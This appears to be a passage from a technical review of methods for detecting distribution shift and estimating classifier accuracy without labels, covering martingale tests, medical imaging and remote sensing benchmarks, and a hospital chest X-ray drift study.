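The heart-disease comparison is uneven because the Detectron used boosted decision trees and the softmax test used a small neural network. More importantly, all three shifts were harmful, so the results show that the Detectron detects harmful shifts but don't show whether it ignores harmless ones. The Detectron also assumes covariate shift. If the correct labels change while the inputs stay the same, no test can detect the change without new labels. And since the Detectron is a one-off test, running it daily at the 5% level again gives a 79% chance of a false alarm in a month.

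*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines a martingale with labels that arrive after each prediction. Once a separate martingale detects a change in the inputs, the method gives more weight to the reference examples that resemble the new inputs. If more young patients arrive, for example, young patients in the reference data count for more. The main martingale then raises an alarm only if the model's errors still look abnormal after this reweighting. That happens when the relation between inputs and labels has changed, or when the new inputs are too unlike the reference data for reweighting to work.

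The experiment used CIFAR-10 batches that mixed clean and brightened images, where δ is the share of brightened images. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm at the weakest brightening with δ below 0.5, a shift the paper considers harmless. The weighted martingale raised no alarm there or at medium brightening with δ = 0.6, but it did at the strongest brightening with δ = 0.7. Because the brightening and δ increased together, the experiment can't show which of them caused the alarm.

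On three tabular datasets where the relation between inputs and labels changed, the weighted martingale took 116 to 190 inputs on average to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. Both had a false-alarm limit of 1%.

The guarantee assumes that, given the set of inputs seen so far, the next input doesn't depend on their order. Earlier versions of the paper left out this assumption. Pictures of a foggy car park violate it, because fog in the last ten pictures makes fog in the next one likely, while fog in ten pictures from last month doesn't.

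### Do results carry over to other kinds of image?

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested free monitoring software on aerial photographs. They trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on two others with the same classes, so this was a covariate shift with δ = 1. The shift was harmful, lowering a ResNet-18's accuracy from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of the new collections and a vision transformer's from 98.8% to 91.5%.

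The batch tests used windows of 16, 32 or 64 shifted images. With the ResNet-18, detection rates generally rose with window size. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two distributions where the KS test takes only the largest gap, had a high detection rate even with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance had a low detection rate in small windows. The ranking of the tests changed with the classifier and the new collection. The main results don't include false-alarm rates for clean windows. Without those rates, a high detection rate doesn't show that a test can tell shifted windows from clean ones, because a test that always raised an alarm would also detect every shifted window.

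The six per-input detectors were much weaker, with AUROCs between 0.713 and 0.773 and an FPR95 between 83% and 88%. If this FPR95 is the share of shifted images accepted, MSP accepted 83% of them. The classifier labelled 84.4% of the shifted images correctly, so anywhere from zero to about 19% of the accepted ones could have been silent failures.

Per-input detectors gave a result within four milliseconds. A batch test must wait for its window to fill, and the reported processing times don't include that wait. At one photograph per second, a drone would need about a minute to fill a window of 64.

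*OpenMIBOOD* tested 24 per-input detectors using 14 datasets and found that rankings from ordinary photographs mostly don't apply to medical images. The table shows AUROCs for moderately different images, such as slides from other tumour types or videos with other surgical instruments.

| Detector | Tissue slides | Surgical video | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 |
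| ViM | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 |
| ASH | 0.560 | 0.402 | 0.765 |
| MSP | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 |
| Energy | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 |

ASH beat MSP on ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, but on surgical video it rated shifted images as more normal than clean ones. In general, scores based on a network's features did better on medical images, and those based on its outputs did better on photographs. Medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may make their features easier to model, but *OpenMIBOOD* does not establish the cause.

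The classifier was overconfident on shifted images, which is a common problem. When it labelled an instrument "grasper", its average probability was 79% on clean images and 94% on images from robotic surgery, which showed different instruments.

The Mahalanobis distance over all layers had the best results, but much of its success came from differences in scanners and staining. It performed much worse on slides from the same scanner and institution that differed only in tumour type. The method also used examples of shifted images to weight its layers. It might help a hospital that expects a new scanner, but its score of 0.918 is weaker evidence that it would detect an unfamiliar disease.

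### Can accuracy be estimated without labels?

Some methods estimate the classifier's accuracy on an unlabelled batch without testing for shift. One of the simplest is average thresholded confidence (ATC). On clean data, the engineer finds the confidence level that 96% of pictures exceed, matching the classifier's 96% accuracy. If only 85% of a new batch exceed it, she estimates an accuracy of 85%. The weakness of ATC is that it would count the tractor in the earlier example, with an MSP of 0.999998, as a correct prediction.

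*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured how well a method's scores ranked the models by true accuracy, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The paper calls a method effective if its correlation is above 0.7. The "Agreement" method in the table uses how often different models give the same label.

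| Shifted data | Effective methods, of 10 | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Corrupted ImageNet images | 4 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Wildlife from new camera locations | 0 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 2 | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 1 | 0.05 | −0.53 |

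The methods worked best on artificial corruptions, the kind of data earlier studies had used most. They often failed on natural changes, and did worst on groups of people for whom a shortcut the classifier learned in training gives the wrong answer. For example, one classifier had learned to associate blond hair with women and confidently mislabelled blond men, and none of the ten methods was effective on that dataset.

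A high correlation means that a method can pick the best of many models for a given dataset, but the car park's owner needs to know whether his classifier's accuracy has fallen below 93%. If every estimate were 20 percentage points too high, the correlation would still be 1, and an owner with a single classifier would see no sign of the drop.

### Evidence from hospitals

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) is a retrospective study of 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a three-site hospital system in Ontario before and after COVID-19 arrived. The classifier labelled them for 14 conditions other than COVID-19. An MMD test on the classifier's outputs combined with an autoencoder's features detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each after a delay. The classifier's average AUROC hardly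 changed throughout.

By that measure the shift was harmless, like the new angles in COIL-100, and a monitor that tracked only AUROC would rightly have raised no alarm. But decisions at a fixed threshold can get worse while AUROC stays the same. In a separate experiment that varied the mix of hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for some individual conditions changed more. Kore and colleagues didn't correct their p-values for repeated testing, so some of the dips below 0.05 could be false alarms.

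They then created shifts by changing the mix of patients. With 4,000 X-rays in each sample, a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30%. They don't know why the two age groups differed. When they increased the proportion of men, the p-value fell below 0.05 at a 40% increase with 4,000 images, but with 500 images it never fell below 0.1. A hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays a day would need 20 days to collect 4,000.

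This study used stored images, so nobody at the hospital received or acted on the alarms. Reports of monitoring in daily operation are rare. *FAMOS*, itself a simulation, mentions only a few recent ones. The cases that become public tend to be failures. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review, mentions a widely used sepsis alert that had to be switched off during the pandemic because it couldn't adapt to the changing patient population. NHTSA's count of nine Tesla incidents is similar evidence for cars, but it can't be used to calculate the monitor's detection rate because it leaves out the drives on which the monitor warned in time.
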